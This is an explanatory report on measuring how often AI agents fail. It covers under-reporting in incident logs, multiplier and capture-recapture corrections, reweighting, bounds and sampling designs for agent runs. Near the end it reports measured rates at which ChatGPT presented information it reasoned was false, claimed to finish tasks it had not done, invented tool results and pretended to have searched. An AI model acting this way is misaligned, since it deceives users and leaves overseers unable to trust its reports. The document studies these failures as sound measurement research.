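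NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023. The monthly average rose from about 400 in the early days to 8,841 in 2023. But NASA warns that the reports cannot show how often events occur, and the FAA says they "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some people do not know about the system, and different groups have different reasons to use it. The waiver probably affects who reports, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain than one who only noticed a hazard.

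The counts also vary with the amount of flying. They fell by 39% in 2020, which NASA attributes to the pandemic's effect on operations. Airline flight crew sent 52.1% of the reports in the year to September 2024 and maintenance staff sent 3.3%, but these shares do not show whether maintenance staff encounter fewer problems or report fewer of them. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the public database.

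NASA tried to measure event rates directly with a survey of pilots, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the ideal method would have been to sample from a list of all flight legs (single trips from take-off to landing). The survey team judged this uneconomical and perhaps impossible, so it sampled pilots and asked them to recall events.

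*Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that an expert review concluded that the results of a survey of pilots should not be used to measure rates or trends. The National Academies, which published the review, noted that pilots often seemed to round their answers to numbers ending in 0 or 5. Inaccurate answers matter most for rare events. If 1,000 pilots correctly reported 10 events in total, one more pilot who entered 20 by mistake would triple the total. A survey that asks managers how many agent errors they corrected last year would have the same weakness.

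Flight recorder data does not depend on memory. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out that it can cover every flight by a properly equipped aircraft, although it does not show what the pilot intended. Researchers could use the recordings to find events and then check which ones pilots had reported to ASRS. They would have to match the recordings to the reports before NASA removed the identifying details. This confidentiality encourages people to report, but it makes the reporting rate harder to measure.

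### The same study for agents

An insurer could run a validation study on its claims agent. Suppose the agent handled 100,000 claims last quarter. The insurer draws 2,000 at random, and experienced staff rework each one from the policy and the original documents, without looking at the incident log. They find that the agent got 60 claims wrong, then check the log and find only three of the 60 in it.

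**reporting fraction = failures in the sample that staff had already reported ÷ all failures the search found in the sample**

The fraction is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. It estimates the reporting probability for this log, and analysts could use it as a multiplier for similar records. The draw has to be random because if the insurer reworked only claims that had prompted a complaint, it would examine the failures staff were most likely to know about, and the fraction would be too high.

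The insurer would learn very little from the same sample about what share of failures reaches a public catalogue. If only one failure in 1,000 became public, the insurer would need to find 4,000 failures to expect four public ones. At a 3% failure rate, that means reworking about 133,000 claims, more than the agent handled all quarter. The insurer could more practically measure the share in two steps. The search gives the share of failures that reach the insurer's log, and a check of the whole log gives the share of logged failures that become public.

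Under-reporting is harder to measure for agents than for hospitals because agent records are less consistent and may not survive. Classen and colleagues could use one tool in three hospitals because the charts contained the same basic material, such as test results, nursing notes and a discharge summary. One firm's agent log may show the whole run, while another's shows only the final payment. Some logs are gone before anyone tries to search them, since model developers may delete text after 30 days or never store it, and a deployer may not have kept a copy. If careful firms keep better logs, a study of the surviving logs will probably overstate how much other firms report.

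A firm that keeps full logs has an advantage over a hospital, whose charts contain only what staff and instruments entered. Software can record every tool call automatically, much as a flight recorder does with flight data.

Road crashes also differ from agent failures in the physical evidence they leave. A damaged car often leads to an insurance claim even when the driver avoids the police, which gives researchers a second record to check. Some agent failures leave a similar trace, such as a $120 refund for a $60 lamp, which will not match the returned stock. But if an agent overlooks an urgent email, the email itself may be the only evidence. Reviewers could look for triggers, such as a reversed payment or an employee redoing the agent's work, but these would mainly reveal failures that somebody had already noticed. To learn how many failures the triggers missed, reviewers would also have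 to read some runs in full, as the physician-led team did in the hospital study.

Agents also change much faster than hospitals or roads. Classen and colleagues published their results more than six years after the patients' stays, and Blincoe and colleagues based their 2019 figures on reporting rates from around 2010. A deployer may replace its agent's model, instructions and tools within months. The fraction of failures that staff report may stay stable for longer than the failure rate, because it depends partly on staff habits and company rules. But updating the agent can change that fraction too. If an update stops an agent from crashing but leaves it miscalculating deductibles, the remaining failures will be harder to notice, and staff will report a smaller share.

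Regularly checking small samples would help a firm keep track of its agent's failures. In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) reviewed 20 random patient records every month for four years at a Swedish hospital and compared the adverse events they found with voluntary reports. An insurer could do the same with the claims its agent handles, but if the agent failed on 3% of them, checking 20 a month would reveal only about seven failures a year. The insurer would need a much larger sample to tell whether its staff were reporting a larger share of the failures.

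## Corrections that can be applied to the existing record

The insurer in the validation study reviewed a random sample of an agent's work, but most people who want a failure rate can't do that and must start from existing records. Statisticians can correct these records in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption. To use a multiplier, an analyst must know the probability that a failure is reported. Bounds require almost no assumptions but give a much less precise answer.

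### Multipliers

The simplest correction scales up the count:

**estimated failures = recorded failures ÷ reporting fraction**

The insurer's staff had logged three of the 60 failures that reviewers found, or 5%. If the log for the whole quarter contains 150 failures, the estimated total is 150 ÷ 0.05, or 3,000. The confidence interval for the logged fraction ran from about 1% to 14%, so the true total could be from about 1,100 to 15,000.

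For that quarter, the insurer would do better to ignore the log, because its random sample gives the failure rate directly. Reviewers found 60 failures in 2,000 claims, a rate of 3% with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3% to 3.8%. A multiplier is useful for records that nobody has sampled, such as the next quarter's log or another insurer's. The resulting estimate is correct only if staff reported the same fraction of failures in those records as in the sampled quarter.

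Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a multiplier applied to data very different from the data it came from. In 2025, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Earlier research had found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 gives 1.24 million victims. But the 4.8% comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017, covers consumer fraud in general, and includes complaints to many organisations besides the FBI. People who lose their savings may also complain more readily than people who lose $40. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in the harm estimate as low.

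Nobody has measured what fraction of agent failures becomes public, and borrowing a fraction from another field could produce almost any estimate of the total number of failures. The table shows estimates made by scaling up the 92 safety failures in the Agent Incident Registry using fractions from medicine and road safety.

| Source of the fraction | Share reported | Estimated safety failures |
|---|---:|---:|
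| Voluntary reports in three US hospitals | 1% | 9,200 |
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies | 6% | 1,500 |
| US road crashes in police records | 47% | 200 |

The highest estimate is 47 times the lowest, and nothing in the registry justifies choosing one over the other. The true number could also be well outside this range.

Dividing by the share of failures a log catches also multiplies any mistakes in the log. If 30 of the insurer's 150 log entries were really a clerk's errors, dividing by 5% would add 600 agent failures that never happened. The correction doesn't work on an empty log either, because zero divided by 5% is still zero, and a log that catches 5% of failures has about a one in twenty chance of being empty after 58 failures.

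### Comparing two periods

An analyst who does not know the reporting probability may still be able to tell whether agents are improving. Dividing one period's count by an earlier one gives:

**ratio of counts = ratio of exposures × ratio of failure rates × ratio of reporting probabilities**

If people are equally likely to report a failure in both periods, the change in the failure rate can be calculated from the number of reported failures and the number of runs. For example, if a catalogue's annual count of failures rises from 200 to 500 while the number of runs doubles, the failure rate has risen by 25%. If people also became twice as likely to report a failure, the failure rate has instead fallen by 37.5%.

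Stable reporting habits are not enough if the mix of work changes. In the invented example from the first section, insurance runs were three times as likely to fail as coding runs, but their failures were far less likely to be recorded. Suppose insurers then increase their runs from 100,000 to a million and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 1,100,000 | 2,000,000 |
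| Failures | 13,000 | 40,000 |
| Failure rate | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Recorded failures | 503 | 530 |
| Recorded failures per million runs | 457 | 265 |

Recorded failures per run fall by 42% even though the true failure rate rises by 69%. Calculating a separate ratio for each kind of work avoids this error, but it requires enough records of each kind, and this example starts with only three insurance records.

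Mengesha and colleagues designed a framework for estimating trends from imperfect sources. The analyst begins with a precise question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count and over what period. One such question would be how many of the claims that agents settled for US insurers were underpaid in each calendar year. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

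1. An authoritative source that measures the quantity directly.
2. A combination of partial sources.
3. A range that experts consider plausible.
4. No estimate at all, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Incident databases mostly provide a minimum count of harms, since the true number cannot be lower than the number recorded. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

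Automated vehicles are the framework's best-documented case. US regulators recorded 537 incidents of injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mileage for those years was harder to find, so the researchers used an industry association's figures and Waymo's announcements to estimate it at about 57 million and 187 million miles. Incidents per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of incidents nearly doubled.

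The researchers then gave each of the four numbers a margin of error and simulated many possible combinations. They estimated a 91% probability that exposure rose while harm per mile fell. That figure depends on their judgement that the mileage estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.5. With a factor of 2, the same formula gives roughly 60%.

Allowing analysts to abstain prevents some bad conclusions. In Verizon's annual data breach reports, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 one year to 50 the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects noise and changes in who contributed data to Verizon, so they draw no conclusion about the trend, even though a simple ratio would make large firms look much safer. An analyst studying underpaid insurance claims would also have to abstain,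 because insurers don't publish how many claims their agents settle or get wrong.

The chatbot estimates described earlier show how quickly reporting can change. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The estimated number of bad replies about suicide or self-harm rose only 1.7-fold, so the probability that a bad reply was reported would need to have risen 3.6-fold in a year. Six of the 12 incidents were safety tests or articles about a general pattern. Without them, the implied rise in reporting probability is about 1.8-fold, but counts of two and six are too small to establish its size.

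*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts to estimate how the incident rate for generative AI as a whole has changed. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and moderated content. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, the volume of data models process, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

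The researchers tested this result by removing one or two data series at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. But this test cannot detect a bias that most of the series share. The researchers suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing and heavily outweighs the extra reports that public attention brings. If reporting across the whole index had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the failure rate would not have improved.

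The researchers also acknowledge biases in the other direction. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and their figures include harm that they prevented. OpenAI's figures may count several complaints about the same incident. Several data series have no data for 2023, and the number of lawsuits depends on lawyers as well as on harm. The researchers conclude that the incident index is a weak measure of how often AI goes wrong. It is even weaker for deployed agents, because many account bans concern people misusing AI and most of the usage data comes from consumers.

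### Overlap between catalogues

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents:

**estimated incidents = number on list A × number on list B ÷ number on both**

Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 12 appear on both. List A therefore contains 30% of the incidents on list B. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. The two lists contain 88 different incidents between them, so 112 are on neither.

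The calculation assumes that being in one catalogue makes an incident no more or less likely to be in the other. Two catalogues that rely on the news break this assumption, because a widely covered story is likely to reach both. The extra overlap makes them look more complete than they are. Specialised catalogues look less complete than they are. If one collects security weaknesses and the other accidental deletions, they will share few incidents however complete each is.

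| Incidents on both lists | Different incidents found | Estimated total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 97 | 800 |
| 12 | 88 | 200 |
| 24 | 76 | 100 |

Mengesha and colleagues say the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so using the overlap between them to estimate the total number of incidents would tend to give too low a figure. The analyst would also need to clean both lists first. When the researchers searched the OECD's monitor for chatbot incidents involving self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. If the analyst fails to recognise that the same incident appears on both lists, the measured overlap is smaller and the estimate rises.

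Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates while compiling their registry, but they warn against using them for capture-recapture. Their sources overlapped and were not random samples, so the duplicates are not a valid basis for estimating how many incidents nobody disclosed or found.

More complex models can allow for some of the dependence between sources. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used one database of 1,562 incidents in which migrants died or went missing. They sorted the sources for each incident into international organisations, governments, charities and the media, and treated each category as a list. Their model lets the lists depend on one another and on the number of deaths. It estimates a total of 2,170 to 2,952 incidents, so the database holds 53% to 72% of them. Incidents with few deaths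 had slightly more than a 60% chance of being recorded, compared with about 75% for larger ones.

A researcher could apply the same approach to an agent catalogue by sorting each record's sources into journalists, security researchers, companies and courts. The catalogue would need to list every type of source that reported an incident, not just the first one an editor found. Zens and Sigman caution that their method relies on untestable assumptions, and that the estimate will be too low if the media repeat other sources in ways the model does not capture. Agent failures would be harder to count than deaths at sea because people often disagree about whether an agent failed.

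No version of the method can count incidents that had no chance of reaching any list. If agents also underpaid 5,000 insurance claims and nobody noticed, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 200.

### Reweighting the records

Reweighting gives more influence to records from groups that the catalogue under-represents, so that the mix of records matches the known mix of use:

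**weight = group's share of use ÷ group's share of records**

Imagine a catalogue of 100 failures, 90 by coding agents and 10 by customer-service agents, although each group accounts for half of all runs.

| | Coding | Customer service |
|---|---:|---:|
| Records | 90 | 10 |
| Share of runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each record | 0.56 | 5 |
| Serious failures | 18 (20%) | 6 (60%) |

Without weights, 24% of the failures are serious. With them, the figure is 40%.

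This correction weights each group by its use, so it doesn't account for differences in failure rates. If customer-service agents failed three times as often as coding agents, they would account for three quarters of all failures, and 50% of all failures would be serious. The weights also don't correct for selection within each group. If a serious customer-service failure were ten times as likely to be recorded as a minor one, about 13% of that group's failures would be serious, rather than the recorded 60%.

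Large weights make the result less precise. Reclassifying one customer-service record from minor to serious would raise the weighted share by five percentage points. The 100 weighted records provide about as much information as 36 records with equal weights.

Weighting cannot correct for a group whose failures have no chance of being recorded. Suppose agents that handle medical records account for a fifth of all runs, but hospitals never disclose their failures. An analyst who leaves this group out is assuming that its failures resemble everyone else's. If coding and customer service each account for 40% of runs, and all three groups fail equally often, the analyst would still report that 40% of failures are serious. The true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 52%, depending on what share of the hospital failures are serious.

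*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures, but includes only companies registered with the US securities regulator. It therefore leaves out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Giving Alphabet's records more weight would not fill this gap, because those records don't show how OpenAI discloses its own failures.

Kumar and colleagues reweighted their records by disclosure route and point out that they took the mix of routes from the registry itself. This made levels of autonomy easier to compare, but it could not make the records representative of agents in use.

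### Bounds

An analyst who is unwilling to guess about unseen runs can still calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates:

**overall rate = share observed × observed rate + share unobserved × unobserved rate**

Suppose a company monitors 30% of its agents' runs and finds that 2% of those fail. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if none of the unmonitored runs fail, to 70.6%, if all of them do. The width of this range, 70 percentage points, equals the share of runs that the company does not monitor. Doubling the number of runs would not narrow the range if the company still monitored only 30% of them.

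A modest assumption narrows the estimate considerably. If the failure rate in unmonitored runs is between half and five times the rate in monitored ones, it lies between 1% and 10%, and the overall rate is between 1.3% and 7.6%. But the company needs to justify those limits. It might check a few unmonitored runs, or argue that the unmonitored agents do similar work with the same model.

The calculation can also work backwards from a limit on the overall failure rate. Suppose an insurer would refuse to cover the company's agents if that rate exceeded 5%. It would exceed 5% only if more than 6.3% of the unmonitored runs failed, which is just over three times the observed rate. The insurer may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate the failure rate of the unmonitored runs.

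*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes a way to estimate how much of an apparent link between automation and harm in records such as the AI Incident Database could be due to selective reporting. It would apply bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed for such problems, including in a 1990 paper on treatment effects. The range between the bounds widens as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows. The proposal describes the method but does not include any calculated bounds.

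Kumar and colleagues calculated bounds for uncertain labels. They judged that an AI system itself had acted in 380 of their records, of which 124 (33%) involved realised harm. In 113 records across the registry, it was debatable who or what had acted. Relabelling those records to minimise or maximise the share involving realised harm gives a range of 27% to 42%.

That range does not account for undisclosed incidents. Realised harm appears in 38% of all 487 records. If the registry contained exactly half of all agent incidents, the overall share with realised harm could be anywhere from 19% to 69%.

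### What today's data allow

Any multiplier applied to the public record would be little more than a guess until somebody measures what fraction of agent failures are reported. A firm that has completed its own validation study could use the result to correct its log for the next few months, as long as the agent, the work and the reporting rules stay much the same.

Estimating trends is more promising where a source records successes as well as failures. GitHub pull requests record both for some coding work, and model developers could cover more by classifying sessions the same way each quarter. Trends in public catalogues are especially unreliable for 2026, because that summer's searches of old records mean an analyst cannot assume stable reporting.

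Capture-recapture could produce a rough estimate of how many agent incidents were visible enough to become public. A researcher could start by matching Manifold's 59 incidents with the Agent Incident Registry's records for the same months, using one definition for both. If the two lists drew on the same news stories, the estimate would probably be too low. The estimate would also be of little use for counting quiet failures such as underpaid claims.

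Reweighting could correct some of the emphasis on coding in descriptions of agent failures. The best-known figure for coding's share of agent use is based on tool calls, not runs, so an analyst should repeat the reweighting with several plausible shares of runs. If the main finding depends on which share is used, the catalogue cannot support it.

Any firm that knows what share of its agents' runs it has checked can already calculate bounds on their failure rate. Nobody knows that share for agents across the economy. Public catalogues of failures also omit the successful runs needed to calculate an observed rate, so without further assumptions the bounds on the overall failure rate are close to 0% and 100%.

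## Drawing a random sample of agent runs

A random sample of agent runs avoids the guesswork of correcting existing records, because the researchers choose which runs to examine and know each run's chance of selection. A failure can enter the sample even if nobody noticed it at the time. The statistical methods are well established, so the main difficulties are getting a complete list of runs and persuading firms to open their records.

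### Deciding what to measure

"How often do AI agents fail?" is too vague to answer with a sample. A workable version is "Of the runs that agents started for US employers between 1 January and 31 March, what share failed?" This version specifies the population, the period and the unit.

The sampling period should cover more than a week or two. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The rates often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed when OpenAI replaced it, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation.

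Reviewers also have to wait long enough for failures to show. The retailer did not find the mistaken lamp refund from October until 5 November, so a reviewer who graded that month's runs on 31 October would have passed that run.

The failure rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per agent, per run or per tool call. Suppose an insurer has three agents, and each failed run contains exactly one bad tool call.

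| Agent | Runs | Calls per run | Failed runs | Failures per run | Failures per call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims | 90,000 | 10 | 900 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Coding | 9,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Fraud investigation | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20% | 0.1% |
| **All three** | **100,000** | **20** | **2,000** | **2%** | **0.1%** |

All three agents get one tool call in 1,000 wrong, but a fraud investigation run is 20 times as likely to fail as a claims run. An engineer trying to make tool calls more reliable would want the failure rate per call, while a manager deciding which tasks to give to agents would want the rate per run. The average of the three deployments' per-run rates is 10.3%, which describes a typical deployment rather than a typical run, because the claims agent does 90 times as many runs as the fraud agent.

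The researchers must also decide whether to measure failures or their consequences. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* breaks expected loss into the probability of failure, the probability that a failure causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. If an agent gets 3% of claims wrong, 20% of those errors reach policyholders and each of these costs $180, the expected loss is $1.08 per claim. Another insurer's agent might get 6% of claims wrong, but if staff catch 95% of the errors and the rest also cost $180 each, the expected loss is $0.54 per claim. Researchers can estimate all three quantities from a sample if reviewers follow each failed run to its outcome, but the estimates of harm will be less precise because they rely only on the runs that failed.

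### Building the list in stages

A sampling frame is the list of units from which researchers draw a sample. Nobody has a list of every agent run in a country. A multi-stage design gets around this by drawing large units first and asking for detailed lists only from those it selects:

1. **Firms.** The researchers draw firms from a business register, such as the one the US Census Bureau uses for its survey of business trends.
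2. **Deployments.** Each selected firm lists its agents and what they do, and the researchers draw some of them.
3. **Runs.** For each selected deployment, the firm or its vendor lists every run that started during the period. The researchers draw some runs at random and ask for full records of only those.

Each list can have gaps. The Census Bureau's register covers employers, so it would miss a freelance programmer with no staff. A firm's list of agents may be incomplete, since 82% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had discovered an agent they hadn't known about. The researchers could look for missing agents in invoices from model developers and in employees' expense claims. The list of runs must include those that crashed or that a user stopped, because a log of completed tasks would leave out many failures.

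Researchers can exclude some units on purpose, which is called a cut-off. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) distinguishes this from undercoverage, where units are missing from the frame, as when a web survey misses households without internet access. Leaving out firms with fewer than five employees might save a lot of money, but the resulting failure rate would not apply to those firms.

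Researchers also need rules for counting runs and agents. If an agent works through 500 refunds overnight, each refund is a separate task and should count as a run, even if the software logs the whole night as one job. An insurer and its software vendor might both list the same claims agent, so researchers should count it once, under the insurer whose work it does.

### Weighting each failure

A run enters the sample only if the researchers draw its firm, then its deployment and then the run itself. Its inclusion probability is therefore a product:

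**inclusion probability = chance of drawing the firm × chance of drawing the deployment, given the firm × chance of drawing the run, given the deployment**

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator weights each failure by the inverse of this probability. If πᵢ is the inclusion probability of run *i*, then:

**estimated failures = sum of 1 ÷ πᵢ over all failed runs in the sample**

In the following invented study, the researchers include every large insurer but only one in 100 small retailers.

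| | Large insurers | Small retailers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of drawing the firm | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of drawing the deployment | 1 in 4 | 1 |
| Chance of drawing the run | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 10 |
| **Inclusion probability** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 1,000** |
| Runs examined | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures found | 10 | 100 |
| Estimated runs | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Estimated failures | 100,000 | 100,000 |

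The estimated failure rate is 200,000 in 12 million, or 1.7%. Without the weights, it would be 110 in 3,000, or 3.7%, because retailers supplied two thirds of the sample but only a sixth of the runs.

A failed run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection adds 1,000 to the estimate in one sample out of every 1,000 and nothing in the others. On average, it adds one. This is true of every failed run, so the average estimate over all possible samples equals the true number of failures, regardless of why agents fail or who complains.

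Random sampling requires that every run have some chance of selection. If the firm leaves an agent off its list, that agent's failures can never count toward the estimate.

Researchers calculate the failure rate by dividing the estimated number of failures by the number of runs. If they don't know the number of runs, they can divide by the sum of the sampled runs' weights instead, and this ratio is called the Hájek estimator. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which estimates the failure rates of language models for code, notes that the Hájek estimator is more stable when inclusion probabilities differ greatly.

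### How many runs the study needs

When reviewers find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of finding no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3:

**95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

If there are no failures in 30,000 runs, the limit is therefore near 1 in 10,000. The table also includes the cost of review at $10 a run, enough to pay a clerk $40 an hour for 15 minutes.

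| Upper limit | Runs needed, with no failures | Cost of review |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $30 million |

A single failure in the 30,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 6,300.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 from ChatGPT. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if the sample contained at least ten examples of it, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore about 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the limit of about 0.4 per 100,000 that the rule of three would have given.

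Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than setting a limit on it. To estimate a 3% rate to within a fifth of its value, reviewers would need about 3,100 independent runs, and for a 0.1% rate, about 96,000. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that when defects are rare, estimates from a simple random sample are unbiased but vary widely.

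### Why runs from the same firm tell less

Runs at the same firm are not independent. If one insurer gives its agent last year's table of deductibles, hundreds of its claims will fail for the same reason, and examining more of them will reveal little about other insurers. The design effect measures how much this clustering reduces the information in a sample. With *m* runs from each firm and a within-firm correlation of ρ:

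**design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ**

A correlation of 0 means that knowing which firm a run came from doesn't help predict whether it failed, and a correlation of 1 means that each firm's runs either all succeed or all fail. With 200 runs from each of 50 firms and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or 10.95. The 10,000 runs then provide as much information as about 913 independent runs. If the failure rate were 3%, the margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 10,000 independent runs.

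The table compares this design with others, assuming that bringing each firm into the study costs $5,000 and reviewing each run costs $10.

| Design | Total runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 firms, 200 runs each | 10,000 | 10.95 | 913 | $350,000 |
| 50 firms, 2,000 runs each | 100,000 | 100.95 | 991 | $1,250,000 |
| 200 firms, 50 runs each | 10,000 | 3.45 | 2,899 | $1,100,000 |
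| 1,000 firms, 10 runs each | 10,000 | 1.45 | 6,897 | $5,100,000 |

Reviewing ten times as many runs at the same 50 firms adds the equivalent of only 78 independent runs. No number of runs could take those 50 firms past 50 ÷ 0.05, or 1,000. Adding firms helps much more, but each one is expensive to recruit. The most economical number of runs per firm balances the two costs:

**best runs per firm = √[(cost per firm ÷ cost per run) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]**

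Here it is √(500 × 19), or about 97 runs per firm. With that many runs from each firm, estimating a 3% failure rate to within half a percentage point would take about 268 firms and 26,000 runs, and cost about $1.6 million. Unequal weights would raise the cost.

Clustering also raises the upper limit that the rule of three gives for the failure rate. If 10,000 independent runs produced no failures, the limit would be about 1 in 3,300. If those runs came from 50 firms, with the same correlation, it would be closer to 1 in 300.

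The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for agents across firms. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreements between developers and coding agents persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same code repository, so the correlation is unlikely to be zero. A pilot with 20 or 30 firms could produce a rough estimate before anyone paid for the full study.

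Agents at different firms may also share a model, so a faulty update to it could make hundreds of firms' agents fail in the same week. A random sample would still give a fair estimate for the quarter it covered, but that estimate could be a poor guide to the next quarter.

### Oversampling high-stakes work

A simple random draw could miss the most important uses. If 1% of firms were hospitals, a random sample of 200 firms would contain no hospitals about 13% of the time. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. The strata here could be defined by both the firm's sector and the stakes of the agent's work.

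The researchers must rate the stakes of each run before they see how it turned out. They could base the rating on what the agent has permission to do, such as changing a patient's medication or paying out more than $10,000.

Suppose that 10,000 of a million runs are high-stakes. A simple random sample of 5,000 would contain only about 50 of them. If two of those failed, the 95% confidence interval for the high-stakes failure rate would run from 0.5% to 14%. The researchers could instead take 1,000 of the 5,000 runs from the high-stakes group:

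| | Routine | High-stakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs in the population | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs examined | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each run | 247.5 | 10 |
| Failures found | 40 | 40 |
| Estimated failures | 9,900 | 400 |

The interval for high-stakes work narrows to between 2.9% and 5.4%, but the margin of error for all runs widens from 0.28 to 0.31 percentage points. The weights keep the overall rate correct at 1.03%, whereas the unweighted share of failures in the sample is 1.6%.

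The best split depends on the purpose. Neyman allocation, which minimises the error in the overall rate, samples each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its outcomes vary. Here it would examine only about 98 high-stakes runs, too few for a hospital regulator who cares mainly about those. Researchers would also have to guess the variation in advance, but a wrong guess would only make the estimate less precise. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) includes a proof that the weighted estimate stays unbiased under any allocation, as long as each stratum contributes at least one randomly drawn unit.

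A firm could run a smaller version of this design continuously. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method that samples platform content daily, gives some items a higher chance of selection, records that chance and weights the results accordingly. The same method would suit an agent's log.

### When firms refuse

Even a random draw of firms can produce a biased sample if some decline to take part. Suppose researchers select 200 firms and 120 agree. Agents at those firms fail in 2% of runs, while agents at the 80 that refused fail in 5%. If every firm has the same number of runs, the true rate is 3.2%, but the study reports 2%, and its confidence interval doesn't account for the firms that refused.

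Losses build up at each stage. Suppose 60% of firms take part, those firms list 80% of their deployments, and the logs of 90% of the selected runs survive. The researchers then see only 43% of the runs they meant to sample.

Researchers can give extra weight to small insurers that took part to represent those that refused, but this works only if the two groups' agents fail equally often. That assumption would break if an insurer refused because its lawyers were already worried about underpaid claims. Without any assumption about the firms that refused, the failure rate in the 200-firm example could be anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2%.

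A better remedy is to follow up some of the firms that refused. The researchers could pick 20 of the 80 at random and put much more effort into persuading them, perhaps by sending reviewers to do all the work or by asking for fewer runs. Each of the 20 would stand for four refusers. If all 20 agreed and their agents failed in 5% of runs, the combined estimate would be 3.2%, the true rate. If only ten agreed, the researchers would still know nothing about firms like the other ten, which represent a fifth of the original sample.

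A law could require the selected firms to take part, which would prevent most refusals. It would also have to require them to keep their logs, since a firm that had deleted its logs could comply without supplying any data.

Firms with confidential records could allow the analysis to take place on their own systems, so that only the totals leave the building:

1. The firm prepares a list of all its runs for the period and sends the researchers a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone edited the list.
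2. The researchers then publish a random number that determines which runs the software selects.
3. Reviewers bound by confidentiality examine those runs on the firm's systems.
4. The firm releases the number of runs examined and the number that failed, along with the weights.

The firm commits to its list before it learns the random number, so it cannot remove an embarrassing run after seeing the selection. It could still leave runs out of the original list, so the researchers should compare the list's length with the firm's bills from its model developer.

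### Random samples of real traffic so far

Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT study is the nearest published example. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, mainly wanted to forecast how a new model would behave by having it answer old conversations, but they also measured its behavior after release. For GPT-5.4, they drew a uniform random sample of user turns from 12 to 26 March 2026, and another model graded ChatGPT's reply to each one. The table shows four of the 20 categories.

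| Misbehaviour | Rate per 100,000 replies | Roughly one in |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presenting information as true despite reasoning that it was not | 322.3 | 310 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 259.1 | 390 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 206.8 | 480 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 35.2 | 2,800 |

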